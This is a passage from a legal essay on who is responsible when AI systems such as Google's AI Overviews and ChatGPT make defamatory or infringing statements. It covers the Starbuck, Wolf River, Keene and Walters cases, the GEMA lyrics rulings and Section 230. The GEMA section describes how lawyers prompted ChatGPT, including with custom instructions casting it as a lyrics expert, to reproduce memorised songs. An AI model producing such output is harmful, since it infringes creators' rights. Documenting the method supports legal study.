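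Google asked Judge Adams to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 she refused. In Delaware, a complaint survives this stage if the plaintiff's version of events is possible, even if not probable. Adams considered three elements of libel under this low standard.

The first was publication, which requires that a libel reach someone besides its victim. Google objected that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. Adams held that Starbuck did not need to name them. He had described two people who asked him about things they had read in the output of Google's AI, and he alleged that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on the AI for this number while claiming that its output was habitually false. Adams replied that she could not assume, against the plaintiff, that the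 output was always false.

The second element was fault. The parties agreed for the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by the people at Google responsible for the statements. Adams thought Starbuck's letters might have described the same falsehoods and reached employees who could have corrected them but did nothing. Google had relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won, but Adams noted that the judge in that case ruled after the parties had gathered evidence.

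Adams also gave some weight to the AI's alleged admission that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagreed with politically. Claims Journal (2026) reported that she would not rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". The letters are much better evidence, because a chatbot generates statements about its own design or its other users the same way it generates everything else, and the opinion mentions no evidence that this one had access to Google's records. Adams called the theory "sensational" and said the court could revisit it after discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence.

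The third element was damage. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of actual harm, and cited the *Nichols* case about the shooting in Memphis. Adams answered that emotional distress counts as harm in Tennessee, and that Starbuck had described his fear that someone might attack him or his family because of the accusations. Starbuck's complaint was therefore good enough under the law of either state.

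Section 230 does not appear in the opinion. For this motion, Google assumed that an AI's output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable. The ruling therefore sets no precedent on whether generated text is the company's own, and Google can still raise Section 230 immunity later. If the AI did invent its sources, Google would struggle to name anyone else who provided the information.

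### Wolf River Electric and James Keene

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews in March 2025. Its staff had noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Some former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. According to the complaint, as described in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of the websites the overviews linked to reported such a lawsuit. Four of the company's officers are also plaintiffs because some overviews named them.

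If the complaint is accurate, the case closely resembles the one in Munich and would be a good test of Section 230, because a judge could use the links to compare what Google's system had received with what it published. So far, the parties have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, but The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that Judge Bryan ruled in January that Google had done so too late. Wolf River had served its complaint in March 2025 with a letter that put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The ruling, the latest one reported, supports returning the case to the Minnesota court where it began and does not address who made the accusation.

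The Illinois case of James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, has gone further. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says that Judge Durkin let part of his libel suit over AI Overviews go ahead in September. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", when the Wikipedia article did not say so. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September. The alleged miscitation of Wikipedia is a good example of Henderson and colleagues' worry about citations.

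### Appeals and bills

A recent appellate ruling may delay an answer from the higher courts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it immunity under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, criticizes the decision for making it harder for services to end lawsuits early. An operator denied immunity for generated text will also usually have to wait until the case ends to appeal, and may settle before then. A plaintiff can appeal at once if the judge dismisses the whole case.

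Congress does not appear to have settled the question either. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have stated that the immunity does not apply to generative AI. It did not become law. Supporters called the bill a clarification, but Henderson and colleagues note that introducing it implied some chance that existing law does protect AI.

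Brown opposes a blanket exclusion because responsibility may depend on what the user asked for and what safeguards the company had. Such an exclusion would also treat invented accusations and accurate summaries the same way, although Volokh's point that the victim would have nobody to sue applies mainly to invented accusations.

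## Do prompts, source links and warnings shift responsibility away from the company?

Besides claiming immunity, a company can dispute its responsibility for a claim in its AI's output by pointing to the part others played. It can argue that the user asked for the text, that the claim first appeared on the linked pages, or that anyone who read the warning should have known not to believe it.

### Asking for song lyrics

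GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. LG München I's judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (42 O 14139/24), describes how GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics out of ChatGPT. They named a song and asked what its lyrics were, or how the chorus went, and then asked for the first and second verses. For some requests they used custom versions of the chatbot with web search switched off. In the instructions for these versions, they described the chatbot as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

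OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for the results. The court applied *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act), a criminal law concept that distinguishes a perpetrator from someone who only helps. It held that OpenAI had this control because the company had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for the models' architecture, whereas the prompts had specified no content (paragraphs 263 and 277). Typing a question that triggered the copying did not make the user the person who copied. The court contrasted ChatGPT with online radio recorders, whose users count as the makers of the recordings.

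They left operators one possible way to avoid responsibility, writing that control could pass to the user if the user provokes the output. Paragraph 277 gives no example of provocation, and the word "could" leaves open whether provocation would be enough.

The OpenAI ruling is not final, and Reed Smith's *GEMA Notches a Second Transatlantic AI Copyright Win in Germany* (2026) describes the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The second win was a judgment of 31 July 2026 against Suno, which Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes as a US AI music generator. Suno made the argument about users more forcefully than OpenAI had. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI*, it called GEMA's prompts "complex" and "deliberately aimed at infringing copyright". The same Munich court found them simple and open-ended. SKW Schwarz gives the more useful reason, that the prompts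 did not control the specific content of the outputs.

That is a better reason than the prompt's simplicity, because a prompt's length is a poor guide to which claims the user supplied. Someone can ask for a formal ten-section report on a company, with a table and a glossary, without making any claim about the company. "Write that Tarnwick Press stole my money" is short and simple, but it contains the whole accusation.

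The lyrics cases are about copying, so they should be applied to claims with care. ChatGPT reproduced the first four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's song "Männer" word for word, and OpenAI was liable for that output even though it had not written the lines. Control over an output is therefore a good reason to hold a company responsible for it but a weaker reason to call the company its source. When the system makes something up, the company is both responsible and the source. ChatGPT gave a recognizable chorus for the song "36 Grad", but when the lawyers asked for the first verse, it invented one. That verse came from neither the songwriters nor the lawyers' prompts, so it originated in OpenAI's system.

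The EU's Court of Justice may soon take a different view of the user's role. In the press publishers' case about Gemini, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes the dispute as one about internet users' "now routine recourse" to chatbots for information, including news. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if its business model includes the infringing use, or if it has not taken adequate steps to prevent that use, as the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес reports in *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026). This approach depends less on what one person typed than on what the system regularly does when people ask ordinary questions. It would suit libel fairly well, because an operator whose chatbot often merges information about firms with similar names can hardly blame the customer who happened to ask about one of them.

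### A neutral question, a loaded question and a request to invent

Suppose three people ask a chatbot about Tarnwick Press, the invented publisher of local history. The first types, "What do customers say about Tarnwick Press?" The chatbot falsely replies that the firm also trades as Tarnwick Publishing Services and charges for books it never prints. Like a request for the lyrics of a named song, the question sets only the topic, so the operator is responsible for the false connection.

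The question "Is Tarnwick Press a scam?" should be treated the same way, although it sounds more hostile. It mentions an accusation without making one, and the answer could be "no". In the Munich case, Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam".

The second person's question, "Why does Tarnwick Press cheat its authors?", is loaded because it assumes that the firm cheats. If the chatbot replies that the firm does so by charging for books it never prints, it accepts the user's general accusation and adds a specific one of its own. It could instead say, as a librarian could, that there is no evidence of cheating. The loaded question may explain the error and give the user a share of the blame, but it does not account for details the user never mentioned.

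The third person asks the chatbot to invent a newspaper report in which Tarnwick Press steals its authors' savings. This user supplied the accusation and knows it is made up. If the user then posts the report as real news, the user is its principal, in Goffman's sense, even though the chatbot chose most of the words. This is the clearest case of provocation. It also answers Miers's worry that people might bait a chatbot into libelling them, because someone who dictates an accusation can't reasonably complain that the company made it.

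Even then the operator may still bear some responsibility. It may have ignored obvious signs that someone was using its product to produce forgeries, which would be a different wrong from making the accusation. Invented text can also spread without the request that explains it. According to LG München I, OpenAI offers its users public links to their chats, which search engines can index. If another AI system later retrieved the paragraph about stolen savings and presented it as news, the person reading that answer would have done nothing to provoke the accusation.

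### How often readers follow the links

In the Munich publishers' case, Google also argued that its overviews linked to sources users could check. The Munich court assumed that users take an overview as a complete answer, while the Berlin court assumed that they recognize it as a summary of search results. There is some evidence of what real users do.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses data from 900 American adults who had installed an app that recorded their browsing. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18%) produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with a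 summary (26%) than a page without one (16%).

The comparison between pages with and without summaries is less reliable than the 1% figure because Google did not assign summaries at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People who ask a question often want one fact, and some of them might have left without clicking anyway. Pew also ran the searches again between 7 and 17 April to see what the results pages had contained, so some participants may have seen a different summary or none. It collected at most three of the links cited in each summary and so could have missed clicks on the others, but it also credited the summary with any click on a page that appeared both there and among the ordinary results. These errors would have to be very large for clicks on the cited links to be common.

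Even the few readers who click may not discover a mistake. If a linked page contradicts the summary, a reader who opens that page will see the problem. But a reader can confirm that the system invented a claim only by checking every source, and 88% of the summaries in the Pew data cited three or more. In the Munich case, a reader would have had to go through every linked page to learn that Google's system had invented the connection. Links are therefore least useful against invented claims, which the operator can't blame on anyone else.

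Pew's numbers support the Munich court on whether people check sources. They also count against the assumption in cases such as *O'Kroley* that a misleading preview does little harm because a click would clear it up. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know 'information generated with AI should not be* goes further and treats the Pew findings as support for the court's view that an average user reads an overview as information from Google itself. That doesn't follow, because a browsing record shows where people went next, not whom they thought they were hearing from. A person can ignore every link and still think the overview reports what the websites say, or open three and still hold Google responsible for every word.

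The Pew data don't address that point, which was central to the Berlin ruling. Researchers would have to ask readers directly, for instance by showing separate groups the same false sentence with links, without links or under a newspaper's name, and asking each group who should correct it. The Berlin court's description of users may well be accurate, but the browsing data count against any further claim by a court that such users can protect themselves.

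A link also cannot change where a claim came from. If the trade magazine accused Tarnwick Publishing Services of fraud, the accusation is the magazine's whether or not anyone links to it. Citing the magazine does not make it the source of an accusation against Tarnwick Press that it never made. Links are still worth providing because they help readers check what the magazine said, and they may let the victim find the original accuser and complain to them as well.

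A wrong credit can harm the person who receives it. GEMA also objected that ChatGPT attributed garbled lyrics to the songwriters, but LG München I rejected this part of its claim. For two of the songs, ChatGPT had credited the bands, not the songwriters. The other texts were still recognizable versions of the songwriters' own work, and the false credit affected only their professional lives, and not seriously enough. Their position would have been stronger if ChatGPT had credited them with an unrelated text. A newspaper is closer to that situation when an AI system cites it for an accusation it never printed.

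### The radio host and the journalist

The leading case on warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*. It was apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). In May 2023, a journalist was writing about a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, the journalist asked ChatGPT to read the complaint online and summarize it. The ABA Journal reports that the journalist asked repeatedly. ChatGPT replied that Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, although the foundation's lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

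Pointing to the prompt or the source would not have helped OpenAI much. A request to summarize a document does not suggest that anyone in it is an embezzler, and the document did not accuse Walters. But the journalist had seen warnings that some of ChatGPT's information might be wrong. The court refused to dismiss the case early, but on 19 May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

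Her first ground was that the output was not defamatory. She asked how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood it (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025), and found that, given the record and the warnings, no reasonable person would have taken it as actual fact (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025). She wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information" (MLex, *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025). Bloomberg Law adds that Walters had not shown that the journalist believed the accusation.

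The second ground was fault. Public figures have to prove actual malice, so OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins its statement of facts by calling Walters a nationally known public figure. Cason found neither actual malice nor negligence. Gibson Dunn, another of OpenAI's law firms, says she adopted all its arguments. The firm had argued that nothing showed that OpenAI knew the journalist would receive a false answer or recklessly disregarded the risk. It had also argued that OpenAI was not negligent, because the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and went to great effort to warn users about those that remained.

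The third ground was that Walters could not recover any damages, which is unsurprising if the only reader in the case did not believe ChatGPT's statement. Wilson Sonsini describes the grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won even if an appeals court had rejected one of them. None of the grounds was that someone other than OpenAI had made the statement.

### Whether a general warning covers a particular falsehood

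The first ground depends heavily on who the reader was. A journalist writing about a lawsuit has a reason to check what it says. The homeowners who reportedly cancelled contracts with Wolf River Electric wanted to know whether to trust a contractor, and they acted on what they had read. A judge could accept everything Cason wrote and still decide for the contractor, by asking how a reasonable reader in the homeowners' position would understand the overview.

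The journalist's actual disbelief is also different from what a reasonable reader would have thought. The disbelief is strong evidence that this output did Walters no harm. It is weaker evidence about whether the sentence made an accusation, because a newspaper that prints a plain and serious accusation has made it even if a sceptical reader doesn't believe it.

A general warning gives people little help in judging a particular sentence. Suppose a chatbot carries a warning that it is sometimes wrong, and the reader knows that this means one statement in ten. If the chatbot states that a roofing firm has been convicted of fraud, a reader with no other evidence should put the chance that this is true at about 90%. Most people would hire someone else even if the chance were only 20%, so the firm loses the job although the warning was honest and the reader understood it. The warning also applies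 to the chatbot's statement of the firm's opening hours, so readers can't use it to work out which sentence to doubt.

A specific warning works much better than a general one. Google later added a warning against confusing the Munich publisher with the dubious company. This changes the answer's meaning, because a reader who sees both names also learns that they belong to different businesses. The general warning "AI can make mistakes" does not correct the false connection. It is closer to "it is rumoured that", which is no defence under the repetition rule.

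A general label sometimes keeps readers from taking any sentence below it as a factual claim, which is why nobody reads the murders in a crime novel as accusations. But a company that offers factual answers can't want its users to read them that way. LG München I notes that OpenAI advertised its chatbot with the slogan "Get answers. Find inspiration." Users would have no reason to ask ChatGPT about a lawsuit if the warnings made them disbelieve everything it told them. As long as they believe most of it, some of them will believe the false parts too.

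The overviews in the Munich case carried no general warning, so Google could rely only on what people know about AI. OpenAI, by contrast, could point to warnings that one identified reader had seen. The Munich case therefore doesn't settle how a German court would treat an overview with a prominent warning above it.

The two cases also differed in the remedy sought. Walters wanted damages, for which American law requires fault. A company that tests its system, reduces errors and tells users about the remaining ones has taken more care than one that does none of this, so the warnings were relevant even apart from their effect on the reader. The Munich publishers wanted only an injunction, so evidence of Google's care would not have helped it much. Taking care also includes acting on reports of specific errors. Once someone has written to the company about a particular false accusation, as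 Starbuck says he did, a general warning that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute for correcting it.

Without the warnings in the journalist's exchange, ChatGPT would still have been the source of the accusation against Walters, though another reader might have believed it. A link to the foundation's complaint would have helped a careful reader catch the error more quickly, but it would not have supported the accusation, because the complaint does not mention any embezzlement by Walters. A different prompt could have changed more. If the journalist had typed in the accusation and asked ChatGPT to put it into better English, the journalist would have been its source. But if ChatGPT had then added that the accusation came from the foundation's complaint, that would have been a new claim the journalist had not asked for.

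## Can a company call an arrangement its own for one purpose and someone else's for another?

Social media companies describe their feeds differently in different lawsuits. When a state tries to dictate what a feed may contain, the company calls the feed its own expression, protected by the First Amendment. But when someone sues over a harmful post in that feed, the company calls the post someone else's information and claims immunity under Section 230. Critics accuse the companies of switching positions to suit the case, and AI companies now face a similar accusation over generated text.

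### Feeds as expression

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited large platforms' ability to remove posts or make them less visible. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. Justice Kagan's majority opinion also gave guidance about feeds. According to Calvert's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* (2026), she regarded Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as protected expression because the companies choose "what third-party speech to display and how to display it".

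Kagan was writing about feeds that apply a platform's own standards, such as a rule against hate speech. She left open the status of a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, giving them what they seem to want. McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, therefore reads the ruling as covering little more than a platform's enforcement of its content guidelines.

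Justice Barrett joined the majority but had doubts about some algorithms. In a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, she described people who decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting, because it carries out a human choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like, or a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content. If the tool determines what is hateful, it is unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice.

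An AI Overview resembles her protected example even less, because nobody at Google decides which claims about a firm will appear in a particular overview.

### The inference in Anderson v. TikTok

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a dare she had seen in a TikTok video. The app's algorithm had recommended the video on her For You Page, a personalized feed. Her mother sued, and the trial court dismissed the case under Section 230. In August 2024 the Third Circuit revived much of it in *Anderson v. TikTok*.

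The judges reasoned that Section 230 protects a service only when someone sues it over another party's expression. Under *Moody*, a platform that curates other people's posts engages in its own expression, so the judges concluded that recommending the video was TikTok's own speech and fell outside the immunity. As Rasin (2024) notes, they described TikTok's algorithm as not based solely on what users do online, which was their answer to the question Kagan had left open.

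The argument is weakest where it infers that a video is TikTok's expression because the feed is. A feed can be TikTok's expression while each video in it remains the expression of the person who made it, just as an anthology's editor does not become the author of the poems. Calvert similarly objects that arranging other people's posts into an "expressive mosaic" does not turn any of them into the platform's own speech.

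Booksellers are a good counterexample to the Third Circuit's inference. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. One reason was that such a law would lead shops to stock only the books their owners had inspected. The Court thus protected the shop's ability to offer a wide selection without treating the bookseller as the books' author.

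Nylah's mother, however, complained about the selection itself. TikTok's system, not the person who made the video, selected it for a ten-year-old. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) accepts the result to the extent that the claims were about TikTok's own design, but not the court's reasoning. That is the better way to defend the ruling, because a court can examine the company's own alleged wrongdoing without first deciding whether the company was expressing anything.

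### The case for immunity

The Second Circuit had held in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), five years before *Anderson*, that Section 230 covers recommendations. The plaintiffs accused Facebook of giving the militant group Hamas a platform that enabled attacks on US citizens. The judges called "arranging and distributing third-party information" an essential result of publishing, in a passage that Meta quotes in a 2026 petition to the Supreme Court. They added that websites had been deciding where to put other people's material and whom to show it to since the early days of the internet.

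After *Moody*, the Fourth Circuit reached the same result in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025). The plaintiff, a daughter of one of the people murdered at a Charleston church in 2015, argued that Facebook's design had radicalized the killer, Dylann Roof. According to Goldman, the majority reasoned that she could not show the algorithm to be dangerous without also showing that it favoured one type of content over another. Her claim therefore depended on what other people had posted.

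The best argument for these decisions comes from the statute's history. Congress passed Section 230 partly to undo the Prodigy ruling, which had penalized editorial control. If curation turns other people's posts into the platform's own speech, a service again loses its protection by exercising editorial control. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* refers in its subtitle to this risk of a new "moderator's dilemma". Meta's petition adds an argument from the text, which bars courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of others' information. Meta argues that "publisher" would be redundant unless it covered more than "speaker".

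This is a strong argument for protecting the choice to put one post above another, but it is much weaker when the arrangement conveys a claim found in none of the posts, because nobody else provided that claim.

### Where the courts stood in late 2026

In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a divided New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, gave the companies both protections. It held that recommendation algorithms were immune under Section 230 and were also protected editorial speech. The case arose from the racist murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the state's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. But for Meta, Google and Reddit, the court relied on causation instead, holding that the gunman's actions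 were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their platforms.

Judge Halligan cast the deciding vote. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged an addictive design. She also wrote that the court's older test of "traditional editorial functions" does little to settle whether what modern platforms do counts as such a function.

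In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), two Rohingya women alleged that Facebook's algorithms had promoted hatred of their people in Myanmar. The Ninth Circuit held in April that, under its precedents, matching users with content is publishing even if the users did not ask for that content. All three judges wrote or joined separate opinions arguing that those precedents go too far. Judge Berzon, who had protected Ton Cremers's newsletter in *Batzel*, would have limited the word "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, according to the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Curley (2026) reports in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta opposed the request in June.

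Nevada's highest court has denied social media companies protection under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The state sued Meta over features such as endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications, which it says addict children. The court held that Section 230 did not cover these features because the state was attacking Meta's design and not the content of users' posts. It held that the First Amendment did not cover them because they were not expressive enough. Both conclusions can be right if playing a video automatically expresses nothing and the harm does not depend on what the video shows. Meta argues that they "both cannot be right", and its objection is stronger where the state blames a feature for exposing children to harmful posts, because that complaint depends on the posts' content.

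In August 2026 Judge Davila, a federal trial judge in California, considered a state law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. He compared such feeds to "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" and refused to treat them as the platforms' expression. Crowell & Moring later argued in a client note that if such feeds are not the platforms' expression, they should be immune under Section 230, a question Davila did not address. His ruling is on appeal.

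| Ruling | What the company did | The company's own protected expression? | Immune under Section 230? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anderson* (Third Circuit, 2024) | Recommended a video to a child | Yes | No |
| *Patterson* (Appellate Division, 2025) | Recommended extremist posts | Yes | Yes |
| *Meta* (Nevada Supreme Court, 2026) | Used endless scrolling, automatic playback and notifications | No | No |
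| *Meta v. Bonta* (Judge Davila, 2026) | Personalized feeds for minors | No | Not decided |

The US Supreme Court has not yet answered the question. It avoided ruling on Section 230 in 2023 and later declined to hear *M.P.*, as Stohr (2025) reports in *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*. In August 2026 Meta asked it to review the Nevada ruling and a similar one from Massachusetts. But Meta has also agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle states' claims that it addicted children, according to Law360's *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts Heat On Congress To Act*, and the settlement may make those petitions pointless.

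Crowell & Moring warns that a feature that generates original text could lose both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity. That result would be harsh but consistent. On Barrett's view, the First Amendment protects human choices, and Section 230 protects other people's information. A falsehood that a model generated, and that no person chose or supplied, falls under neither. Winning First Amendment protection would not make up for losing the immunity, because newspapers have that protection and still pay damages for libel when they are at fault.

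### Transformative for copyright, third-party for liability

Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. A court is more likely to allow the copying if it is transformative, meaning it adds something new and has a different purpose from the original. AI companies rely heavily on this idea. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge Alsup held that training language models on books Anthropic had bought was fair use and highly transformative, but he did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated copies.

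OpenAI has used both descriptions. In 2024 it told a court in New York that the New York Times could not stop AI models from learning facts, any more than another newspaper could stop the Times from re-reporting a story. In November 2025 it listed Section 230 among its defences to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Google likewise told the Munich court that its overviews displayed other people's information.

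These positions conflict less than they seem to. The fair use defence mostly concerns copying millions of works to train a model, while Section 230 applies to a particular output. A use can also be transformative without making any new claim. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google could scan millions of books, make them searchable and show short verbatim extracts, because this served a different purpose from the books themselves.

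OpenAI's comparison with a newspaper is more awkward for the company. A newspaper may freely use the facts in another paper's story, but under the repetition rule it is liable if the story it repeats is libellous. If a company wants a newspaper's freedom to restate facts, that is a reason to treat it like a newspaper when what it restates is false, unless a statute provides otherwise.

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* raises the copyright side of this question for AI summaries. In February 2025, more than a dozen publishers, including Forbes and The Guardian, sued the Canadian AI company Cohere, alleging in part that its Command models produced summaries so detailed that readers did not need to open the articles. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim over summaries, arguing that they took only facts and differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. Judge McMahon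 refused in November 2025. She thought the publishers' examples went well beyond a limited recitation of facts, and that a jury could find them too similar to the originals. She did not decide whether the summaries infringed copyright or whether fair use would excuse them.

The Third Circuit's ruling on Westlaw's headnotes shows that building a competing product can defeat a fair use defence, but it does not settle how closely a generated summary may resemble its source.

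The publishers also accused Cohere of attributing invented articles to them, and McMahon let that trademark claim proceed too. They therefore allege that the same system copies too much and makes things up. Both allegations can be true because they concern different outputs.

A company would do itself little harm under the material contribution test by arguing, as Cohere did, that it had changed the wording. But an operator that tells a copyright judge how thoroughly its system rewrites articles would help a libel plaintiff in Munich, where the court counted rewording as a reason to find adoption.

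A summary can avoid infringing its source's copyright without becoming the company's own statement, although some lawyers might think it must either stay close enough to the source to infringe or move far enough away to become the company's own claim. For example, "Two authors accuse Tarnwick Publishing Services of charging for books it never printed, which the company denies" takes facts that nobody owns and adds no claim to them. A system runs into one of these problems only if it copies too much of the source's expression or gets the facts wrong.

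### A statement without an author

Text that a model generates without enough human control has no author in American copyright law, yet Google may still be its publisher in a libel case. Both can be true because a text can have a publisher without having an author. A newspaper can be liable for printing a libelous anonymous letter even if nobody ever finds out who wrote it. Copyright law doesn't always treat the person who wrote a text as its author either. When an employee writes a manual as part of the job, American law treats the employer as its author.

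Whether the output is speech at all is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a chatbot company sued over a teenager's death argued that the First Amendment protected its output, partly because users have a right to receive it. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Her doubt helped the plaintiff, who was claiming that the product was defective. The same doubt could hurt someone suing for libel, whose case depends on readers having understood the output as a statement about them.

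### Benefits and burdens

Critics compare the companies to a newspaper, whose editors have a constitutional right to choose what it prints, but which is liable if they choose a libel. They argue that editorial control justifies both the right and the liability, so a company that claims the right should accept the liability. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak?* describes *Anderson* as making First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity "inversely related". On this view, TikTok cannot tell one judge that its feed conveys its values and another that it is only passing on what users made.

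There is a strong argument that it's unfair for a company to call an arrangement its own for one purpose and someone else's for another, but it isn't contradictory, because the legal rules have different purposes. Copyright rewards people for creating works. The First Amendment limits what the government can do to people who publish, whether or not they deserve a reward. Libel law compensates people harmed by false statements, and Section 230 restricts that compensation to encourage services to carry and moderate other people's posts. Congress deliberately let online services act as editors without taking on an editor's liability. That may be unwise, but a judge who applies Section 230 is not contradicting *Moody*.

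The companies make the same argument when it helps them. In its petition, Meta complains that plaintiffs have "ping-ponged" between theories. It says they call its decisions Meta's own to avoid Section 230 immunity, then call them mere functional design to avoid First Amendment protection. But Meta claims both protections for the same decisions, and in *Bouck*, to have the case dismissed, it reused the plaintiffs' own argument against immunity.

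American procedure largely allows this. A defendant may plead inconsistent defences in the same case, since it cannot know which facts the court will accept. But if a party wins by persuading a court of one position, courts may bar it from later asserting the opposite, under a doctrine called judicial estoppel. What a company says in one lawsuit can also serve as evidence against it in another. These limits work best for facts, such as who chose the sources or whether a person reviewed the text, and do little to stop a company from arguing that the same facts have different legal consequences under different statutes.

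A finding of fact from one area of law can also be useful in another. The US Copyright Office, in a decision about ownership, and the Munich court in the song lyrics case, in a decision about infringement, both relied on how little a prompt determines the output. An operator that relies on this fact to deny a user's copyright will find it hard to blame the same user for what the system wrote.

If a company says that its algorithm reflects its own choices about what to show, a judge in a libel case can hold the company to that statement. The admission makes the company responsible for the selection and for any claim the selection itself conveys, but it does not show that the company made the claims inside each item.

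Google and other companies told Judge Davila that their feeds express their editorial judgment. In the perfume case, the Berlin court found that Google had no influence over which sources its AI used. The two statements concern different products, YouTube's recommendations and Google's AI answers, so one does not disprove the other. But a plaintiff who knew of both would have good reason to ask Google's engineers how the AI selects its sources.

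## Does authorship of a claim settle who is responsible for what an AI system does?

Once a court has decided whose claim a sentence is, it still has to decide whether that party was at fault and what the injured person should get.

### A source that owes only a correction

The Munich publishers' case shows that authorship can have limited consequences. Because the publishers asked only for an injunction, LG München I did not have to find that Google had been careless (paragraph 31). The judges ordered Google not to repeat the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and made it pay 80% of the court costs. Google had already changed the overviews, so obeying the order mostly meant keeping the old text from coming back.

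If the publishers had wanted compensation for lost sales, they would also have had to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently. Evidence about testing and error rates would then have been central.

### Fault when nobody knew of the sentence

Fault in a libel case usually depends on what a person knew about a particular statement, such as whether an editor printed an accusation despite having reason to doubt it. Normally, nobody at the company reads a generated summary before the user does. Henderson and colleagues consider it largely fruitless to search for the model's own state of mind, because it has none. A court must therefore consider what the people who built and ran the system knew, and decide how specific that knowledge has to be to establish fault.

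Every company that offers a language model knows that the model will sometimes make false accusations, but few know in advance whom it will accuse, or of what crime. Courts have generally required public figures who sue for defamation to prove that the defendant knew the particular statement was false or was wilfully blind to its falsity. Private people usually need to prove only negligence, but the law is unsettled on whether the company must have been careless about false accusations in general or about this person. A user who passes the accusation on may not know that it is false either. Henderson and colleagues warn that in some cases nobody will be liable.

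### Strict liability, careful design and notice

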